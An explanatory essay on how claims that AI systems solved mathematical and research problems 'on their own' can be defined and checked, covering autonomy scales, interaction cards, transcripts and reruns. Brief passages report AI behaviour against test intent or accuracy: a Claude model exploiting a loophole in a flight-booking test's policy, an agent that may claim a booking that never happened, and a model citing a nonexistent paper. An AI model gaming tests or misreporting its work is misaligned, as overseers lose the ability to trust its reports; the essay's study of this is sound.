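# Can AI systems pursue open-ended goals on their own, and how can claims that they did so unaided be checked?

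## What does it mean to say that an AI system did something on its own?

An AI system does something on its own, or autonomously, when it gets from an instruction to a result without a person steering it in between. AI companies and their users now make claims like this about proofs of open mathematical problems, scientific findings, software projects and accounts that post online. "On its own" usually covers several claims, and people who argue over whether "the AI did it" are often arguing about different ones. Researchers have drawn up scales of autonomy to grade the amount of human help, but these are hard to apply without first identifying the parts of a project and where a person can intervene in them.

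### Models, agents and their records

Suppose someone types a request to find the smallest whole number n for which n² + n + 41 is not a prime number. That text is the prompt. It goes to a model, here a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, the model can only write back an answer, which may be wrong. So an engineer surrounds it with ordinary code, called the harness, which passes along the prompt with some standing instructions and gives the model tools, in this case a way to run Python programs. The model writes a short program that tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The harness runs the program and sends the output back to the model. The first non-prime value comes at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The model writes "40" and stops.

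A model running in a loop like this, able to take many actions with tools before it stops, is called an agent, though usage varies a lot. In *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises one by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and call a system a "workflow" if a programmer fixed the pattern of steps beforehand. In a workflow, therefore, a person did some of the planning in advance. Even a true agent is more than a model. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

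The transcript is the full record of the exchange: the prompt, the standing instructions, the Python program, its output, and the final "40". Many models also write working notes before they answer (try each value in turn, look for a divisor). These notes are called the reasoning trace, and developers often publish only a summary of them. A transcript can also be misleading about the outcome. Anthropic points out that a flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the database contains a reservation.

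### Where a person can enter

The prime-number question takes seconds and leaves a person little to do. A research project gives people many more chances to contribute, and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one in which they did so at several points. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. According to it, all the zeros that determine the prime numbers lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis in that project, but it proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best figure of 41.6%.

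| Stage | What a person might do | What happened in the zeta run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Name it, or name only a field | Sumner named the Riemann hypothesis |
| Stating it precisely | Turn a vague question into one with a definite answer | Mathematicians had done this long before |
| Choosing an approach | Suggest a method, or rule one out | Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, then combined two existing lines of research |
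| Carrying it out | Do a step by hand, restart a stuck run | About 60 subagents, which Claude coordinated, worked for a day and a half; Sumner urged Claude on |
| Checking the result | Find an error and send the work back | Subagents checked first, mathematicians afterwards |
| Selecting what to report | Pick one output among many | Claude wrote up a by-product of the task; Anthropic published it |
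| Writing it up | Redraft or explain | Claude wrote the paper; two mathematicians wrote a short note for experts |

After the opening request, Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". They contained no mathematics, so Sumner didn't find any part of the proof. But human steering, taken strictly, covers any human input that affects which result the system reaches, and these messages probably did. The first 650 ideas had all failed, and the project would presumably have ended there if nobody had asked for another try. Anthropic itself thinks the encouragement helped, since the model had started out sceptical that it could make progress. Deciding when to give up is part of doing research, and in this run a person influenced that decision.

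The checking is easier to classify because it bears on how far to trust the proof and hardly at all on who found it. Subagents refereed one another's arguments, looked for counterexamples and downloaded 54 papers to see whether someone already had the result. Then two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied and validated the paper, and two outside experts examined it. If one of these four people had spotted a gap and told Claude how to close it, the checking would have included human help with the proof.

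### Help that arrives before the run

People also put work into a system before anyone types a prompt. The prime-number question is an extreme case. Leonhard Euler studied the formula in the eighteenth century, and textbooks give n = 40 as the point where it fails, so a model could recall the answer without running any Python. The help would then have come from the training data rather than from anyone during the run, which researchers call contamination.

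Human input can also enter through the harness. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) describes the "scaffolds" now common in AI mathematics, in which several models question one model's answer and go back and forth with it. This seems to improve the results considerably, and no person takes part while it happens, but a person decided that the answers should be questioned. Research agents often start with even more human input. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of 24 systems, most of them built for machine-learning research, and found that 21 disclosed at least one point where a person is involved. In some, a person approves each step. In others, a person starts the system off with a topic, a template, or an existing paper to improve.

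It can be hard to establish whether an AI system had early help, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give infinite speeds. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reported that about 10,000 agents had worked at once for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of progress that he and Alpöge had made on a related problem, and had adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, saying "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

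By OpenAI's account, though, the company began the effort after hearing rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Such a rumour contains no mathematics, but it is a good reason to run 10,000 agents on these problems. Training data may also have helped. Mathematicians working on closely related results had used Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on unpublished drafts, and OpenAI said at first that it could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports this and adds that no evidence shows that the private work trained the model behind the proof. A run can therefore be unaided in the narrow sense that no human steered it between the first instruction and the final result, even if it remains unclear what other people contributed.

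### Correct, new, AI-produced, unaided

Suppose a company announces that its agent has proved a conjecture about which floors a certain shape of tile can cover. Most readers will conclude that the proof is correct, that it is new, that the AI produced it and that nobody helped. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other three are true.

The proof may rest on an unstated assumption that the floor has no holes, which would make it wrong, though still original and entirely the agent's work. It may be correct, but a journal printed the same argument in 1983. Or the agent may have copied it from an unpublished draft that a member of staff had left in the agent's working folder. That proof is correct and new, and nobody intervened during the run, but the AI did not come up with it. Finally, suppose an engineer typed "try colouring the squares like a chessboard" after the third failed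 attempt, and the agent took the hint and wrote every line of the proof itself.

If we translate all four versions into Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, Lean will reject the version with the bad assumption. It will accept the other three, and its output won't distinguish between them.

Even on correctness there is a condition. Lean checks the statement in the file, and this may differ from the statement in the announcement: if the agent had formalised the conjecture only for floors without holes, its proof would pass. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two lines look right. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.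 Lean accepts it as a statement anyway, though it would refuse any proof of it. The gap turns up in real releases too. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, meets the condition. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. These checks all concern correctness, and people have described who produced the certified proof in quite different ways. The communities congratulated Alpöge. Breitner, who wrote one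 of the checkers, calls the proof "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), complains that many people on social media took it for the work of AI alone, when Alpöge had guided the process for months.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Breitner's phrase describes who wrote the proof and Marcus is talking about who steered the work. Alpöge's letter, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is consistent with both. Alpöge had the pair working on combining two quite different ideas and guided them to the right setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also holds that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He may be right, but the letter is only evidence that a person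 steered. It doesn't establish what would have happened without the steering, and nobody has reported running that experiment.

Whether the system had help matters for some purposes more than others. A number theorist who only wants to use the theorem just needs it to be correct. But help is central to judging the system's capability. If an expert supplied the decisive idea, the result is evidence of what the expert and the system can do together, and only weak evidence of what the system would do for someone with no expertise. The zeta run is more informative about the latter because a non-mathematician started it.

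Credit depends on novelty and on who contributed what. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting from a person's credit whatever standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand, and rewarding what remains, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. The rule is harsh, and it makes a person's credit depend on how good the tools are. It is easier to accept Guo's other proposal, that authors disclose which functions the AI performed, such as literature search, proof repair or drafting.

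Someone also has to take responsibility for mistakes, such as the sign error that led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers. Guo counts taking that responsibility as a human contribution in its own right. When an agent does damage, it matters whether someone told it to.

### Specified tasks and open-ended goals

A goal is open-ended to the extent that it leaves decisions to the system, and "on its own" means more when the system has more to decide. Anthropic defines a test task as having "defined inputs and success criteria", and a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The prime-number question qualifies. It would no longer qualify if the prompt were "find out something interesting about formulas that produce primes", because the agent would have to decide which formulas to look at, how to study them and when it had found enough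 to stop.

A problem can be very hard and still be well specified. Mathematicians have been unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, but the problem and the test for success are fixed, and only the method is left open. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains the exact statement, and a proposed formal proof either passes or fails. Much of the evidence from mathematics is similar, because people posed the problems. This is true even of First Proof, a set of test questions that mathematicians took from their own unpublished papers. Posing interesting questions is a large part of research mathematics, as Scientific American notes, and solving someone else's question does not test that skill.

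The zeta run falls somewhere in between. Sumner set Claude a specific task, and Claude failed at it but wrote up what it had found on a related question. Deciding what was worth reporting took only a modest amount of judgement, because mathematicians had been raising the same percentage for years and it was clearly of interest.

Open-ended work is also harder to grade, which makes claims about it harder to check. Anthropic observes that experts may disagree over whether research is comprehensive, and that longer outputs leave more room for mistakes. Even on a specified task, success criteria can give the wrong result. One Claude model failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. In the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, independent checks are relatively strong for coding and execution, where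 one can test whether a program runs, and weakest for deciding what is worth studying and whether a result is real. They treat the top level of their autonomy scale, open-ended research, as aspirational and place no system there.

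## How much human help can a result have and still count as autonomous?

The main definitions of autonomy all let a person pose the question. They disagree about hints, small corrections and who writes the paper, so the same result can be autonomous by one definition and not by another. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) conjectures that AI tools will soon manage some research-level mathematics "with some level of human supervision", at some expense and with some success rate. The conjecture is a template that leaves these levels to be filled in. Anyone who calls a result autonomous has chosen a level of supervision to allow, but often doesn't tell the reader what it is.

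### Grading the system or grading the result

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without its user's involvement. The user is the person or AI system that makes the initial request, and the levels depend on the role the design leaves to this user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over its tasks at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks about preferences and direction while it plans and does the work itself. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

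They illustrate the lower levels with one agent and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user decides to read reports before looking at data, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, delegates the reading to the agent, and does the data analysis. At level 3, the agent does both the reading and the analysis but checks its references with the user. The model and its tools stay the same throughout. Autonomy in this sense is a design choice, and an agent with limited capabilities can have a lot of it. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day in the background without supervision.

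These levels describe how a system was built, but a claim like "the AI proved it alone" is about one result. An agent designed to run with a person only observing can still get a decisive hint from that person, and an ordinary chatbot can solve a problem from a single prompt. The survey of research agents by Ding and colleagues gets closer to describing what happens in a run, because its criterion is whether the system selects the next action.

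Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, grade results instead. (This is Tony Feng of Google DeepMind, not the Feng of the five levels.) Their paper presents Aletheia, an agent in which one part generates a proof, another looks for errors and another revises, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. They rate the autonomy of each result with a letter:

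- H, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI did at most minor work, such as literature searches or routine proofs that the author could have supplied.
- C, human-AI collaboration: both sides contributed in an essential way.
- A, essentially autonomous: the AI generated the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention".

A number from 0 to 4 rates the result's importance to mathematics. Level 0 is fit for an olympiad or a student exercise, 1 is a minor new result, 2 is publishable in a research journal, 3 is a major advance of the kind that the top five journals publish, and 4 is a landmark like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A result rated A0 is fully autonomous but of almost no mathematical interest. Aletheia fully or partly solved four open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and three of these results are rated A0. Feng and colleagues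 rate none of their own results above level 2.

The definition of A depends mainly on the word "essential", which is explained mostly by example. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule in *First Proof*. They wanted to know whether AI systems can solve research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop", so their rule bars people from giving a system mathematical ideas or helping it isolate the core of a problem.

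OpenAI broke this rule in the first round. By its own account, its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts". Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a newsletter post, describes such input as strictly against the rules. The model seems to have produced the strategies itself, with staff only picking out the promising ones. But recognizing a promising approach is a large part of solving a hard problem, so First Proof has good reason to exclude this kind of help. The same suggestions might pass on the Google scale if somebody judged them inessential.

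### Posing, correcting and writing

A person who poses a question to an AI system may then help it very little or quite a lot. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a run with very little help. An agent called Aria worked for about 16 days through four core modules of Iris, a library for verifying software, and proved all 4,257 lemmas in them. A person only had to start the run, and nobody looked at a goal, wrote a proof step or restarted it by hand. Aria also found which lemmas still needed proofs, but it didn't have to come up with the lemmas, which were already in the library.

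People helped more with the solutions to eight problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory that has been growing since 1965. Harmonic's agent Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, solved the problems. In *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, Van Doorn, Judin and colleagues (2026) call all eight solutions autonomous, meaning that Aristotle "developed the proof strategies without human guidance about which mathematical steps to take". This definition allows people to choose and clarify the problems and to write the paper afterwards.

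| Standard | May a person pose the question? | Suggest a step? | Correct small errors? | Write the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's level A | Yes | Only if inessential | Yes | Yes |
| First Proof, second round | Yes | No | No, but small errors don't fail a proof | No, the system writes its solution |
| Kourovka solutions | Yes, and clarify it | No | People edited formal statements | Yes |
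| Aria's run | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |

Feng and colleagues keep the A rating for Erdős solutions in which people corrected minor inaccuracies. First Proof's second round ruled out such corrections, because each system had to solve the problems in one go with no further interaction. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) still passed a proof if it needed only minor revisions, meaning it had a few errors that someone could readily correct. Both groups therefore tolerate small errors, but they differ over whether a person may correct them before the proof is judged.

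Deciding which corrections are small is hard. The referees in that round repeatedly noticed that AI solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Such a gap can take up only one line of a ten-page proof, so an expert who fills it in may honestly remember the repair as minor, even though it was the only step that required an idea. For a claim of autonomy, then, a correction should count as small only if it is easy for someone who doesn't already know how the proof should go.

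Writing the paper is a different kind of help. People wrote the final versions of all the papers that came out of Aletheia's work, because an author answers for everything in a paper, including its attributions, and Feng and colleagues hold that only humans can bear that responsibility. This seems compatible with level A as long as the raw output is public, so that readers can compare its argument with the paper's. It would not be compatible if the author found a gap in the argument while writing and fixed it without saying so.

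### Two papers with help from Aletheia

The best example of an A2 result is a paper on eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of them but did not know how to determine them all. An internal benchmark included one family they had already solved, and a model eventually found a solution they preferred to their own. This encouraged them to try Aletheia on the general problem. A person asked for the eigenweights of groups of type A, one of the standard families of groups, and Aletheia returned a fully correct solution using algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the people who had raised the question. The person then asked about type C and later type D, and Aletheia adapted the same techniques each time.

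That is the whole exchange, according to the paper's human-AI interaction card, a short table of who contributed what. None of the requests contains a method, so the result seems to satisfy First Proof's rule as well. It does worse on Ding and colleagues' question, because a person chose the next step after each answer. On the five-level scale, one could even call this person an operator, since they did the long-term planning.

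The ratings conflict because they apply to different amounts of work. Aletheia worked alone within each request, but a person decided the order of the requests across the project. The order probably mattered little, since the later solutions closely followed the first. The choice of project may have mattered more. Feng and colleagues report that successes are rare and that finding them currently takes some intuition about what AI can do. A mathematician who uses that intuition to choose a question has contributed something to the result, even if the question contains no hint.

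The paper on independent sets divides the work unusually, with an AI system outlining a proof and humans completing it. Physicists sometimes model gas molecules as occupying points on a network, where no two molecules may sit on neighbouring points. Each permitted arrangement is an independent set, and Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wanted lower bounds on the number of such arrangements. Google's Gemini Deep Think proved the inequality they needed for one generalisation. For a harder version with two types of molecule, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas, but no complete proof. Lee and Seo worked out the details and found simpler proofs of their own, in places keeping only Aletheia's statement of what to prove.

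Feng and colleagues rate this C2, and both sides did contribute something essential, but a description of who did what tells a reader more about what the system can do than the rating does. The AI supplied the plan, whereas in collaborations of this kind an expert usually supplies it and the machine carries out pieces of it. If strategy is the hard part of mathematics, the AI's share was larger than "collaboration" suggests. But an outline without proofs is a guess, and two mathematicians had to work out that this one was right. Other models had answered the same prompt, and Lee and Seo found nothing useful in their answers.

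### When people restate the question

Erdős problem 728 shows how much a result can depend on a single message. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Taken literally, this is too easy. If a = n, then a + b − n = b and both expressions equal n!b!, so b can be as large as one likes. The problem needs some condition to exclude such cases, and the statement on the website that collects Erdős's problems was vague about what he had intended.

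According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026 a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but after discussing which version Erdős had meant, people on the website's forum agreed to treat the result as partial. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend its argument to the version the forum had settled on. It answered that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. The theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any fixed ε between 0 and ½, which rules out a = n. It shows that a + b − n can still be close to any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

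Around this time some people believed that the second proof had used a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not autonomous. Barreto explained that he had not passed on any such observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, which helped settle the matter. The Lean proof could not have settled it, because the proof could have been identical if a human had supplied the observation.

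The forum's implicit rule was that people may decide what the problem means but may not help solve it. This rule is reasonable because you can know what a theorem states without knowing how to prove it. Still, the help came after a first attempt, and in the request Barreto told the system that there was more to prove and what it was. A test that allows only one prompt would have ended with the partial result.

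Something similar happened with the Kourovka problems. For Problem 21.147, the people who posed the question replied that Aristotle's counterexample was already known and that they had wanted a non-abelian one, in which the order of multiplication matters. Aristotle then placed the old example inside a larger, non-abelian group. For Problem 21.149, which is not among the eight, Aristotle answered the printed question correctly. One of the people who posed it agreed, but said he had meant to ask a harder question, which remains open. A definition of autonomy that lets people pose the question therefore also needs to specify whether they may revise it after seeing an answer.

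Humans did more in the Kourovka project than restate the question. Van Doorn and colleagues report in an appendix that they avoided famous problems and favoured those that called for examples or counterexamples, which Aristotle is good at finding. They also preferred problems close to what Lean's main library already covered. Aristotle often gave up on open problems, so the people prompting it asked for an outline first or reworded the problem to hide that it was open. They also turned difficult steps into intermediate lemmas and split off key parts as separate problems.

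Disguising an open problem is a lot like Sumner's "keep going" in the zeta run described earlier, because it affects whether the system tries but gives it no information about how to proceed. Turning a difficult step into a lemma gives more help. Someone has to see where the difficulty lies and judge that the step is worth proving separately, which is hard to distinguish from guidance about "which mathematical steps to take". First Proof's ban on isolating the core of a problem seems to cover exactly this.

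The eight solutions probably belong at different points on any scale of autonomy, so a single label for all of them hides the differences. In Problem 21.8, Aristotle itself found a way to translate the objects in question into permutations of a finite set. That left one clear task, to show that these permutations generate all the others, and van Doorn and colleagues describe this step as isolating the core challenge. Aristotle solved Problems 18.50 and 21.24 relatively quickly once the definitions and statements were in place.

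### The Riemann hypothesis and the prize

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't autonomous under any of these definitions. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Levent Alpöge as saying, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Because Alpöge steered the work, the proof is a C on the Google scale, and First Proof's rule would exclude it. For significance, the Google rating is surely a 4.

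Agreement on the letter does not settle who should get the credit, which in this case could come with the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, and the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) followed on 4 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. That may take some time because the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

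The demand for understanding has nothing to do with autonomy, as it would apply equally to an unreadable proof by a person. Credit is a separate problem. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the YouTube channel Numberphile that the institute had reached no conclusion about who deserves it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Bridson added that mathematicians generally care more about fair recognition than about the money. Alpöge has not said whether he will claim the prize.

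Dividing credit was difficult before AI was involved. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down his Millennium Prize because the institute had not also given it to Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) describes this and also reports on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, for which the company will not seek the prize. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents in that run but did not contribute as subject experts. If that is right, the result has a better claim to an A than Alpöge's does. But "coordinated" could mean anything from watching a screen to deciding every few hours which approach should get more agents, and these would get different ratings.

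### Would the result have appeared anyway?

Most of these disputes are about which human inputs were essential. One way to find out is to ask, for each input, whether the result would still have appeared without it.

If an agent fails twice, gets a hint and then proves a theorem, someone could test how much the hint mattered by returning the run to the moment before it. With the same model, tools and computing budget, the agent would continue 20 times with the hint and 20 times without. Repeated runs are needed because the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If the agent succeeds 15 times with the hint, then 14 successes without it would mean the hint did almost nothing, while none would mean it was close to essential. In general, the effect of an input is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it.

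This is a more precise question than "was the human help essential?", and people should ask it when they have the resources to. But it doesn't work well as a definition of autonomy. Every result depends on someone having posed the question and switched on the computer, so if any necessary human input rules out autonomy, nothing is autonomous. Sumner's encouragement in the zeta run may well have been necessary too. People therefore have to decide which kinds of input count, such as ideas, choices between approaches and corrections, before they use the test to measure how much each one mattered.

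The answer also depends on how long the system can run. A hint that is necessary in a two-day run may be unnecessary in a two-month run, if the system would have found the idea by itself in week three. If two people give the same hint, removing only one of them changes nothing, so the test must remove both to show whether the hint mattered.

It is also unclear what counts as the same result. Feng and colleagues rate two papers H partly on a counterfactual about people rather than AI, that the human authors "could have supplied those parts themselves". One of these papers is about the speed of certain algorithms for decision-making under uncertainty. The mathematician Carlo Pagano had already proved a bound that was good enough for the purpose. Aletheia then found a sharper bound than any other human or AI attempt had produced, and the paper uses it. Pagano's proof shows that people could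 supply a sufficient bound, but it is far from obvious that they could have found the sharper one.

Elsewhere, Feng and colleagues rate a result H if talking to an AI led a mathematician to the key idea but the AI made no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. This is inconsistent with making the rating depend on whether a contribution was necessary, but it is probably right. By the same reasoning, a proof should still count as the AI's own if the person only encouraged the AI.

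In practice, hardly anyone runs the test. The Aletheia paper comes closest with a comparison in which Feng and colleagues gave the original prompts to Gemini Deep Think, using the same underlying model. Deep Think failed on all three eigenweight prompts and on the more important of the two independent-sets prompts. It did solve 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice the computing power per problem. The comparison removes Aletheia's harness but keeps the human messages, so it measures what the harness contributed. Measuring the effect of human steering would require running Aletheia without those messages.

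That would be easy for the eigenweights, where there were only three requests. It is much harder in a real collaboration, where each message responds to the one before. Feng and colleagues found the exchange behind another of their C2 papers too messy to replicate exactly, even with the human messages kept in. A fair rerun also has to happen before the proof becomes public, because after that a system with internet access can look it up, and later models may have trained on it. Until then, usually only the people making the claim can do the rerun.

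## What can prompts, transcripts and logs prove about human steering?

Records can prove that a person steered an AI system much more easily than they can prove that nobody did. One message from a person containing the decisive idea is enough to show steering, but ruling it out requires a complete record, and readers can rarely tell whether they have one. Outsiders can seldom rerun the work, so they have to judge most claims by what the claimants publish, which ranges from one sentence to a full log.

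| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of "no human input" | Who vouches for the claim | What they counted as input |
| A summary | The size of the effort and the kinds of message people sent | The wording, and anything the writer thought unimportant |
| An interaction card | Who contributed what, and in which order | How much each request gave away |
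| Raw prompts and outputs | Whether the published exchanges contain a hint | Other sessions, and instructions in the harness |
| A full log with harness code | What the code told the model, and how often it retried | Runs outside the log, and training data |
| A rerun by outsiders | Whether the published inputs are enough to get the result | What happened in the original run |

### Anthropic's 3-SAT claim

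One of the most important AI results of 2026 comes with the shortest kind of record. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth, a conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis. A Claude model refuted it with an algorithm whose number of steps is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n.

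According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". (A token is a word or part of one.) Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The statement doesn't include the prompt, describe the harness (the software used to run the model) or give the number of earlier attempts. Presumably someone asked the model about 3-SAT, so "no human input" must mean none after some starting point. The claim is very strong if the prompt contained only the problem, but most people would call it input if the prompt also named a promising branch of mathematics or listed approaches that earlier runs had ruled out.

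Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic published much more about whether the proof is right, including Lean code and a deliberately short file with the formal statement. None of this material shows who steered the work.

The zeta run described earlier came with a fuller record. Anthropic's summary lists 31 million output tokens over two sessions, 2,400 shell commands and hundreds of Python scripts, as well as Sumner's requests to try again and keep going. People can argue about whether his encouragement counted as steering only because Anthropic reported it. A one-line statement of "no mathematical input" would have been true but would have left the encouragement out.

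Anthropic used different words again to describe an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview worked "semi-autonomously", with "occasional human guidance and nontechnical direction". The company evidently distinguishes between degrees of help, which makes "no human input" somewhat more credible. But it's still unclear whether Anthropic would count a message like "keep going" as input, as nontechnical direction or as neither.

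OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis on the same day, and Novaknown lists the same running time for both companies' papers. This suggests that the result didn't depend on one employee's private insight. But both prompts may have pointed the models in the same direction, and one would have to read them to rule that out.

### Interaction cards

A card tells readers more than a summary because it puts the contributions in order. Feng and colleagues made one for a paper that grew out of Erdős problem 1051, which is about when certain rapidly converging series add up to an irrational number. According to the card, a person gave Aletheia the problem as Erdős and Ronald Graham had stated it in 1980, with a series involving products of two neighbouring terms of a sequence, and Aletheia solved it. People then stated and proved a version for products of d neighbouring terms, and asked Gemini Deep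 Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Deep Think proposed raising each factor to its own power, but supported this only with heuristics. Finally, people weakened a hypothesis so that a quantity only had to take arbitrarily large values, rather than tend to infinity. They completed a rigorous proof and found examples showing that the results are the best possible.

These five entries explain what the paper's C rating means better than the letter alone. The AI solved the original problem alone and suggested one of the generalisations, while people supplied the other generalisations and the rigour. But the card simplifies what happened. Feng and colleagues found this exchange too messy to replicate exactly, so the five entries must summarise many more messages.

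The eigenweights card leaves out the benchmark runs that led to the project. Feng and colleagues describe these runs elsewhere in the paper and report no autonomous progress on most of the problems in that wider effort. Someone who saw only the card would think that three requests had produced three solutions and that there had been no earlier runs.

Each card links to raw prompts and outputs, so a sceptical reader can compare the two. Feng and colleagues suggest that when the AI's part in a result was essential, researchers should publish at least the most important prompts and the outputs that contain the essential new insights. But the researchers would decide which prompts are important, and a dispute about steering may concern one they left out as trivial.

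### Labelling words and counting decisions

*Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Schmitt, 2025) provides a more detailed record. Coloured bars in the margin mark passages as human or AI-written, and an appendix links to conversations with the AI models. The paper is about numbers from algebraic geometry that depend on a list of exponents with a fixed sum. GPT-5 proved that these numbers are largest when the exponents are as equal as possible, and Gemini 3 Pro proved that they are smallest when one exponent equals the whole sum.

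The labels show who wrote the words, but not necessarily who had the idea. Schmitt picked the question as a toy problem for a hackathon. While setting up the software, Claude noticed from the first computations that spreading out the exponents gave larger values (6 for the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, compared with 1 for 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). An automated search soon converged on balanced lists. Schmitt then formulated the conjecture and submitted it to IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level problems. Readers learn from an author's note, which carries the human label, that an AI model found the pattern.

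The account of the benchmark runs is probably the most useful part of the record. Some models proved only the simplest case, some gave false counterexamples, and at least one cited a paper that doesn't exist. Several runs of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro found the same proof strategy, while the only run of GPT-5.1 failed. Repeated success without human intervention is better evidence that a model could find the proof than a label crediting the text to the model. But the list of linked conversations includes Gemini's proof and not the GPT-5 run behind the main theorem. The paper prints that proof with minimal formatting changes and a note about one corrected formula.

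The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that labelling every paragraph takes time and could turn into bureaucracy. Software could do much of the labelling, since it can record which text came from a model. The article also objects that the line between human and AI input is unclear when a person writes the prompt, then selects and corrects the output, which is harder to answer.

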